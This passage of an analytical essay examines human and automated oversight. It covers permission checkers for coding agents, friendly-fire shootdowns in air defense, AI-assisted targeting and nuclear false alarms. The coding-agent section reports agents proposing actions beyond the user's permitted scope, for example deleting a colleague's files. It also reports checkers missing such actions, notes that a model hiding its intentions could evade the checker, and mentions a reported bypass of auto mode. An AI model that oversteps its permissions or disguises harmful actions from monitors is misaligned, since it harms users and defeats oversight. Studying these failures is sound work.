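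That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how many wrong actions people catch. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions may have prevented damage, but that was not among the five most common reasons. Anthropic concedes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

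An interruption is also weaker than a veto, because the agent doesn't wait before it acts. A command can delete a folder in less than a second, and a user who notices can stop only later actions. On the ten-level scale this is closer to level 7, where the human learns of an action afterwards. Interruption is often good enough in software, since developers can usually restore an earlier version. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions through its service for outside developers were irreversible.

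Independent records suggest that people mostly check an agent's work after it has finished. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts. These developers were early adopters, and an AI model classified their responses, so the figures may not hold for everyone.

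Users can correct an agent often and still miss dangerous mistakes. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, users objected about as often as in other sessions. Yet Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in that code, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote. The projects may have differed in other ways, but users evidently let many flaws through while objecting to other things.

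The two sets of records differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. People would have less need to watch an agent constantly if it could detect its own uncertainty, but these results give little reason to rely on that.

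Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action, because this would create "friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The experiment with testers supports that advice for individual prompts. It doesn't show that watching and interrupting works better, and neither set of usage records measures how often people catch problems that way.

An employer could check whether its staff's approvals reflect careful review by planting harmless errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and counting how many the staff stop. They also warn that if developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

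### How often the checkers are wrong

In tests the companies ran or arranged, the checkers missed no more than 17% of wrong actions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found far higher miss rates in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and the Chinese agent Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks in which the request often didn't make clear what the agent was allowed to touch.

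| Source | Checker | Wrong actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | 1,053 prompts in the tester experiment | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex | Artificial actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
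| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code | 24 actions outside the permitted scope | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues | Codex | 84 actions outside the permitted scope | 93% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen Code | 35 actions outside the permitted scope | 80% |

The rates can't be used to rank the products, because each agent proposed its own actions and the tests differed in difficulty. The checkers can be inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's checker three times on the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16. In the original runs, the three checkers blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions, and none was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

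In April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's checker on the same kind of ambiguous request. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the checker approved most of the forbidden actions, and many actions that changed something never reached it.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined to explain its 17% miss rate, the checker recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. This may help explain why unclear requests are so difficult. Anthropic admits that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, though the tester experiment suggests that few people stay that careful for long. Anthropic advises against replacing such review with auto mode on critical systems.

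A checker greatly reduces the number of decisions left to the user. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues follow 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage, and need no approval. Without the checker, the user would have been asked to approve each of the other 720. The checker approves 713 and rejects seven. In four of those seven cases the agent finds a safer way to continue, which leaves three for the user. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the checker does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

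Outside critics are most concerned about deliberate attacks. The programmer Simon Willison prefers a strict sandbox to AI-based protection, because an AI checker may not behave the same way every time. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its latest models through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that a security researcher found a way past auto mode in late August. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the reported success rates of 60% to 80% come from only five attempts each.

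### Facts that neither the user nor the checker can see

Some wrong actions look harmless because the command does more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, which also replaced part of the source code with a comment. Claude Code's checker allowed the command, which was what the user had requested. A checker that received a short report of the command's effects had enough evidence to block it. A person who saw only the command would have had the same difficulty as the airline pilots who missed the side effects of a runway change.

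In other cases, the checker lacks information that the user has. One task in the study by Yang and colleagues was to delete old files from certain experiments. The request didn't say that only the user's files could be deleted, so the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the checker approved. Of the 143 forbidden actions in the study, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. More capable checkers didn't solve the problem. One stronger model cut the misses from ten to one, but only because it refused to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block. It also blocked far more permitted actions.

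Stating the rules worked much better. When Yang and colleagues added them to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the checkers missed 8% to 26% of the forbidden ones and blocked only 2% to 3% of the permitted ones. When the agents restarted the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. A user may therefore prevent more harm by writing one sentence at the start than by answering dozens of prompts later. However, the experiment took its rules from the answer key, and a real user would have to think of the right rule before anything went wrong.

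## Case reports from air defense and AI-assisted targeting

Usage records from coding agents cover many decisions, most with minor consequences. Case reports from air defense cover a few decisions that killed people and that investigators later reconstructed, sometimes second by second. AI-assisted targeting is newer, and much less about it is public.

### How Patriot crews came to trust automatic mode

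The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with its own missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if the operator authorizes it (approve-to-execute). In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts it (execute-unless-vetoed). In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile in flight, which amounts to a second veto window.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how crews came to use these modes. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the software is more likely to misidentify what the radar detects. For this reason, when the Army fielded Patriot in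 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each interception by hand. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco write in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) that Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode" in both wars with Iraq. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in 1991, though there were stories of close calls, and the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, but the Army went on to shorten training and staff its crews with less experienced people.

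Tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misidentified aircraft, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that this information never reached operator training. Patriot's culture instead emphasized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practiced fixed drills, and an Army board later judged the system "too lethal" for people trained to such a limited standard. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, these crews had causal power, because they could stop a launch, but poor epistemic access, because nobody had told them that the label on the screen could be wrong.

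### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have.

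The screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler query. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring unit and couldn't see the wider air picture. They had met every requirement in their rules for firing in self-defense.

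Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, and Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals, since the three minutes include the missile's flight and the ten seconds may cover only the last step. By the earlier worked example, even ten seconds would be enough for most people to react to a simple alert. The crew's larger problem was that almost all the information they could see supported the wrong conclusion.

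Only the Tornado's own movement might have corrected the misclassification. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous when the target may be a missile aimed at the crew's own radar. It also helps only in semi-automatic mode, because in automatic mode the system fires while the crew waits.

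The published accounts don't establish which mode the battery was using against the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew "launched the missile", which suggests that they approved the launch. But Hawley traces both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and describes commanders keeping the system in that mode after the first one. The Tornado shootdown is therefore good evidence of misplaced trust, but it may not be evidence about vetoes.

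### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could leave until someone switched a launcher back to ready. In effect, this changed the system from execute-unless-vetoed to approve-to-execute, with switching a launcher to ready serving as the approval.

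On April 2, 2003, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq. In Hawley's account, the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an error later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or forgot under pressure, so the first launcher to become ready fired. As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, its seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

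US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different version. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), its summary said that two batteries and the command center each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. They grew more confident because their reports matched. The command center then ordered the launch of two missiles, whereas in Hawley's version nobody decided to fire.

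Either version is a warning that adding human checks may not prevent a mistake. If Hawley is right, the extra step failed because the officer who took it didn't realize he was giving approval. If Central Command is right, several people checked and agreed on the same mistake. If interference produced both batteries' tracks, the second report raised everyone's confidence without adding independent evidence.

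The Army's board of inquiry thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile and had been trained to trust the system. The crew could still have used the abort function, but it gave them no new reason to change their minds.

### Rare threats and frequent mistakes

In the same campaign, Patriot did well against real missiles. According to a Defense Science Board summary (2005), batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same skies, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With about 60 batteries operating, radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

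With so few real missiles, even very rare misidentifications can account for a large share of launches. Two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, which is 180 times the share of wrong actions in the earlier worked example. In that example, an operator with a 10-second window caught 48% of wrong actions and mistakenly stopped 1% of right ones. If an operator did the same here, the veto would be worth having even when blocking a right launch did ten times as much harm as allowing a wrong one.

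Eleven engagements are too few to make 18% a reliable estimate, and nobody could have known the figure beforehand. But the Army knew that friendly aircraft would vastly outnumber enemy missiles and that its tests had produced misidentifications. Those two facts were enough to show that crews should treat an alarm with some suspicion. The Defense Science Board attributed the mismatch partly to a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks, which did not occur in this war.

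### What the Army changed

The first change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and required its own controllers to authorize each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Patriot units made no further launches in the campaign, but luckily there were no more missiles to intercept. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

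Later changes were more moderate. The Army accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight to the chain of command and taught trainees to question the system's labels. It also tested a coordination center because it believed two people in a van should no longer run an engagement by themselves. In a letter published in Armed Forces Journal's *Controlling armed robots* (2011), Hawley wrote that the Army was slowly backing away from fully automatic use.

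The results were mixed. During a 2006 test of software meant to fix the problems of 2003, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley attributes much of this to poor crew preparation. Eleven years later he reported that training was still too short, that the Army moved people out of the job before they mastered it, and that similar incidents recurred when tests departed from the script.

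Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He predicted the failures and led the Army's human-performance study of them, so he has a stake in this explanation, but the Defense Science Board independently criticized the same trust in the software. Hawley doesn't oppose automatic mode altogether, because he thinks an operator who insists on controlling each shot could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

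### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing some 290 people. The crew misread data that were mostly right, whereas in the Patriot cases the software supplied the wrong label. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft, but no missile could launch until the captain turned a key, so the airliner would have flown on if he had done nothing.

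The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the seven minutes between detection and the decision to fire.

| Time since detection | Distance (nautical miles) | What the tapes show | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 47 | Aircraft at 900 feet | Picked it up on radar while fighting Iranian small boats |
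| About 3:00 | 30–40 | Steady climb, civilian identification code | Briefly registered a military code and labeled the aircraft an F-14 fighter |
| About 4:00 | 28 | Still climbing | Announced that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| About 5:00 | 20 | Passing 10,000 feet | The captain held fire and the warnings continued |
| Just after 6:45 | 12–15 | Still climbing | A crew member began reporting that it was descending |
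| 7:05 | 9–10 | About 13,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 7:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | Missiles hit the airliner |

The console of the crew member who reported the descent would have shown the altitude rising. The captain's air defense adviser had the same figure in front of him but passed on the report without looking. A medical team that studied the crew suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are convinced of a story reject whatever doesn't fit it. Three others in the room also believed the aircraft was descending, though it isn't clear whether they concluded this independently.

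The equipment contributed to the confusion. The large shared screens couldn't display altitude, so the captain depended on what others told him. The military code probably came from another aircraft, because the console that read it was still picking up signals from the area around the airport after the airliner had left. Admiral Crowe, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended exploring a display that would show "ascending" or "descending".

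Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, arguing that the aircraft was flying straight at the ship and not answering warnings, and that without the F-14 label it would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". Both men, who were reviewing the conduct of their own country's forces, defended the captain's decision.

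Crowe's argument reveals a second default, set by local directives that told ships to presume every aircraft coming from Iran was an enemy. Crist ordered the directives corrected. Under the original directives, a person had to approve the missile launch, but someone also had to show that the airliner was harmless. Approve-to-execute offers less protection than its name implies when the target is already presumed hostile. The captain learned of the threat about four minutes before he fired and had less than a minute for the final decision. For most of that minute, he did not have the one figure that suggested the aircraft was not a threat.

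The rules had also become more permissive after an Iraqi aircraft hit another American ship, the USS Stark, in 1987. The Stark had not fired in its own defense, and the Navy then stressed to commanders that they need not wait for an attack before firing. Dekker and Woods describe a similar shift among air traffic controllers.

The crew of the Vincennes added error to good data, and the case is often cited as an example of this, but a fully automatic ship might also have shot down the airliner. Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft. A machine that relied on altitude and the civilian code might have held its fire, but one that followed the hostile label and the announced 20-mile limit would have fired about two minutes earlier than the captain did. He waited because his crew detected no radar signals from the aircraft.

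### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defense unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at a US base in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) reports that Iran eventually admitted mistaking the plane for a US missile.

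*Iran's Accident Investigation Pursuant to the Chicago Convention*, a chapter of a Canadian government team's forensic study, summarizes the sequence of events given in Iran's final report. Someone had misaligned the missile unit by 105 degrees, so its operator saw the airliner coming from the wrong direction. Communication with the coordination center then failed. The operator identified the plane as hostile and fired without the approval his orders required. Days after the crash, a commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the operator had had ten seconds to decide.

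Formally, this design was stricter than the one on the Vincennes. Nothing would happen unless the operator fired, and he wasn't allowed to fire until someone else agreed. But the requirement for agreement was only an order, and the equipment didn't enforce it. When he couldn't reach the center, he had to choose between disobeying and letting what he thought was a missile through. A rule requiring approval is weakest when, as here, the link has failed and the threat looks urgent. A technical lock would have stopped him, but it would also have left the unit unable to fire whenever its communications failed.

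The information the operator needed was available elsewhere. Extracts in AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (2021) describe a plan under which controllers cleared each departure with the air defense sector before the engines started. Iran's investigators found that controllers had done this for flight 752 and that a military center was receiving civilian radar data. Like the hospital's supervisor without the change log, the operator did not have this information, but his own instrument was also giving misleading readings.

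The Canadian team considers Iran's account selective because it relies heavily on the military's version and says little about why commanders left civilian planes in the air that night. The team thinks better planning could have prevented the operator's actions. His mistake is still clear evidence that a person can be the least reliable part of a weapon system, but the people who set up his unit had done it badly, and he could bypass the final safeguard.

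### USS Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, the same type of ship as the Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. Both of the jet's crew members ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, like those that Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the carrier group.

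In this case, both the equipment and the people failed. The Gettysburg's system for identifying friendly aircraft wasn't working, and the people on duty didn't know. The link that shared aircraft positions had also been dropping out for weeks. The investigators still concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given everything available to him. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and took no part in planning that day's flights.

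The investigation found that calls to cease fire went "ignored or unheard", in TWZ's words, and a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. A veto has to reach whoever controls the weapon, and here it apparently didn't. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has introduced 15 training initiatives.

### Lavender and twenty-second approvals

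In air defense, a target's speed limits how long operators have to decide. When AI suggests targets for planned strikes, the pressure more often comes from the number of targets. The best-known allegation concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that Yuval Abraham described in *"Lavender"* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

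According to the officers, Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. The army checked a sample of several hundred, found that about 90% of the identifications were right, and approved the system for general use. An officer then had to authorize each target. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each and reviewed dozens a day, mainly confirming that the person was a man.

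The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts". It said its rules require analysts to examine independently whether each target meets the legal and military definitions. The officers were anonymous, and Israel has published no records of the reviews, so outsiders can't verify the reported 20-second review time or 10% error rate.

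If the officers are right, the arrangement was formally approve-to-execute. At 20 seconds per target, five people working full-time could approve 37,000 targets in about a week. If 10% of the identifications were wrong, that list would include 3,700 people who were not militants.

The content of the check would matter even more than its length. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man whom the system confused with a militant of the same name, or a police officer whose communications resembled a militant's. The officers described both as known kinds of error, and a reviewer making only this check would catch almost none of them, however carefully he looked. On this account, commanders made the real decision when they accepted a 10% error rate, and the officers' approval added little to it.

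If the army's description is accurate, the catch rate would be very different. An analyst who examined the underlying intelligence for each person could find a mistaken identity, but would need far longer than 20 seconds. The dispute is therefore partly about facts that logs would settle, such as how long each file stayed open, which records the analyst consulted and how many targets the analyst rejected.

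### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's Maven system, which the software company Palantir builds, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff select targets. In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

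Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

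The public record still doesn't establish the most important facts: whether Maven suggested the school, who approved the strike, how long that person had to decide and what was on the screen. The rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't measure the time spent on each, because many teams can work in parallel and planners may have reviewed some targets long before the war.

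If outdated intelligence was the cause, a longer review might not have helped. A reviewer who checks a proposed target against the same outdated records will find no discrepancy. The reviewer would have needed a recent image, or a warning that the records were old. The reports of ignored warnings suggest that somebody may have had such information. In that case, the failure would resemble the one on the Gettysburg, where the people who saw the problem couldn't stop the firing.

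### Successes that nobody investigates

These cases count against the idea that adding a person always makes a system safer. They can't show whether people make such systems safer on average, because investigators study disasters and so seldom see the vetoes that worked. The two Patriot shootdowns are consistent with crews having stopped no wrong launches (a catch rate of zero) or 18 others (a catch rate of 90%). The close calls of 1991 suggest that some vetoes succeeded, but Hawley calls those reports anecdotal.

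On July 2, 1988, the day before the Vincennes shot down an airliner, the crew of another American ship, the USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 that they considered potentially threatening, and nobody fired. The Vincennes report mentions this in a single sentence, and only because investigators were explaining why the Vincennes expected trouble. A few successes become famous, such as the false nuclear alarms that officers recognized in time, but these are no more typical than the disasters.

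It is also uncertain whether some incidents count as failures of automated air defense. Press reports attribute the loss of three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. Unless a final investigation finds otherwise, that incident doesn't count as one, even though the victims and the setting resemble those of 2003.

False vetoes are somewhat easier to count, because a missile that gets through usually leaves evidence. Patriot batteries engaged all nine of the missiles that threatened their areas in 2003, so crews wrongly vetoed none of those engagements. But with only nine missiles, crews with a false-veto rate of 28% would still have a perfect record about one time in 20.

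An army could estimate the catch rate by logging every engagement that an operator halted and then finding out what the target was. Aircraft can often be identified afterward, because a friendly jet that survives lands at a known base. The log would also need to include cases where an operator hesitated until the label changed, as the operator in the Tornado case might have.

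## Case reports of false nuclear alarms

The best-known cases of people correctly overruling a machine come from nuclear warning. Between 1979 and 1995, the United States, the Soviet Union and then Russia had four famous false alarms of attack, and nobody launched a missile in response. *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* (Forden) estimates that each probably lasted less than ten minutes. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who call for a "human in the loop" on nuclear weapons are picturing someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer in the third case.

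### How the US system sorted its warnings

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one launched from a submarine can take much less. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the United States watched for both. Satellites looked for the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars then tracked the missiles. A fault or natural phenomenon that caused a false reading in one system was unlikely to cause one in the other.

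The data went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, which passed its analysis to three other command posts. One belonged to Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Some sensors also sent data directly to all four posts. When something looked odd, staff at the posts held a conference call, and more senior people joined if the threat persisted.

| Type of conference | Who took part | Number from January 1979 to June 1980 |
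|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president as well | 0 |

These officers therefore had a lot of practice with harmless alarms. Even if the chance of a Soviet attack had been as high as 1% a year, only about one threat assessment conference in 270 would have concerned a real attack.

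### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, software for testing the computers had somehow put its simulated attack on the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

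Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter in the White House memo *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong, because they could compare NORAD's picture with data directly from the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Senior officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes and saw no need to involve the president.

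According to a National Security Archive headline, however, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Brown's version is more believable, because NORAD's briefers also told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that US bombers and missiles also went on "full alert". But Brown told Carter that commanders had not raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Forden reports that missile crews received a preliminary warning, which may explain why these accounts differ.

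Robert Gates's account of the 1979 alarm may partly describe the alarm of June 1980. In a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes, Gates writes that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom called back to say it was 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. But Forden puts the start of the 1979 alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The 1980 alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and Odom listened in on that one. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and one of them may have merged the two alarms.

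If the story is broadly true, it gives little reason to trust human intuition. Brzezinski was already convinced that the United States had to strike back, and he changed his mind because of what the other sensors showed.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their planes to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles.

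The cause was a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending a message in the format of a real attack report, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff could not see the outgoing messages, so when Strategic Air Command called to ask about the missiles, they could only reply that they had no sign of any.

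Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different data. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

The same fault returned on June 6, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that some bomber crews started their engines again, but this time the officers resolved the alarm without a threat assessment conference.

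NORAD then changed the format of the line check and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski (1980) passed on a Defense Department summary that mentions another fix, a permanent secure phone link between the centers so people could override false computer warnings faster.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported several missiles rising from US missile fields. The sun, a satellite and the fields had lined up so that sunlight glinting off high clouds looked like rocket flames.

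Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites. His training had taught him to expect an enormous first strike, but the system showed only about five missiles. Radar had not confirmed the launch either, though in the first minutes this was weak evidence of a false alarm, because ground radar can't see a distant missile until it climbs above the horizon. He decided that the alarm was false.

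Petrov could not launch missiles and had no say over whether anyone else did, though popular accounts often exaggerate his control. The computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, and Petrov phoned to say that he believed it was false. He did not keep the alarm from his superiors, although Forden and Keating both write that he chose not to pass it on. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm before anyone acted.

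Soviet strategy provided a further safeguard. The Soviet Union planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate with whatever survived. On a warning alone, its leaders would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary command to ready the forces, and they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. This strategy is hard to reconcile with Forden's view that the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the glint had looked like hundreds of missiles.

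Petrov still deserves credit. He contradicted a computer whose designers were proud that it needed no human judgment, and he couldn't know what his superiors would do if he confirmed the alarm. But he dismissed it mainly because the apparent attack was small, a reason specific to that night. An officer who dismissed small attacks and believed large ones would have been wrong in November 1979, when the screens showed the kind of massive strike that planners expected.

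### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles and flew away from Russia. Russian radar crews saw what looked like a missile from a US submarine that could blind their radars by exploding high in the atmosphere, possibly as the start of a larger attack.

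This alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had activated his "nuclear football" for the first time. Activating it lets the president see the situation and talk to his military advisers, but does not order a launch.

Forden writes that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale attack, but also argues that Yeltsin's display must have been reassuring, because Russian satellites were watching the US missile fields around the clock. Forden is inferring what Yeltsin saw. The satellites could show that no massive strike was following from the American mainland, but they couldn't rule out a single missile from a submarine near Norway. The scientists' side had also issued a notification before the launch, but, like the entry in the hospital's change log, it evidently didn't help the people who needed it.

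### Minutes, sensors and expectations

| Alarm | What the equipment showed | Independent evidence | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A realistic mass attack | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Duty officers, then senior officers in conference |
| June 1980 | Numbers that kept changing | Satellites and radars showed nothing, and the command posts' screens disagreed | Duty officers, then NORAD's commander |
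| September 1983 | About five missiles | No radar confirmation | Petrov, who advised his superiors |
| January 1995 | One rocket | Satellites over the US missile fields | Yeltsin and his advisers |

All these people had minutes, whereas the hospital's supervisor would have lost her server after 20 seconds. In 1979, officers needed up to a minute just to notice that the picture was inconsistent, and several more minutes to be sure.

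The second set of sensors mattered at least as much as the time available. The American officers could check NORAD's conclusion against data that hadn't passed through the faulty part of the system. Without that data, the officers of 1979 would have spent any extra minutes studying a convincing simulation on NORAD's screen. A Patriot crew looking at a mislabeled aircraft had hardly anything comparable to check against.

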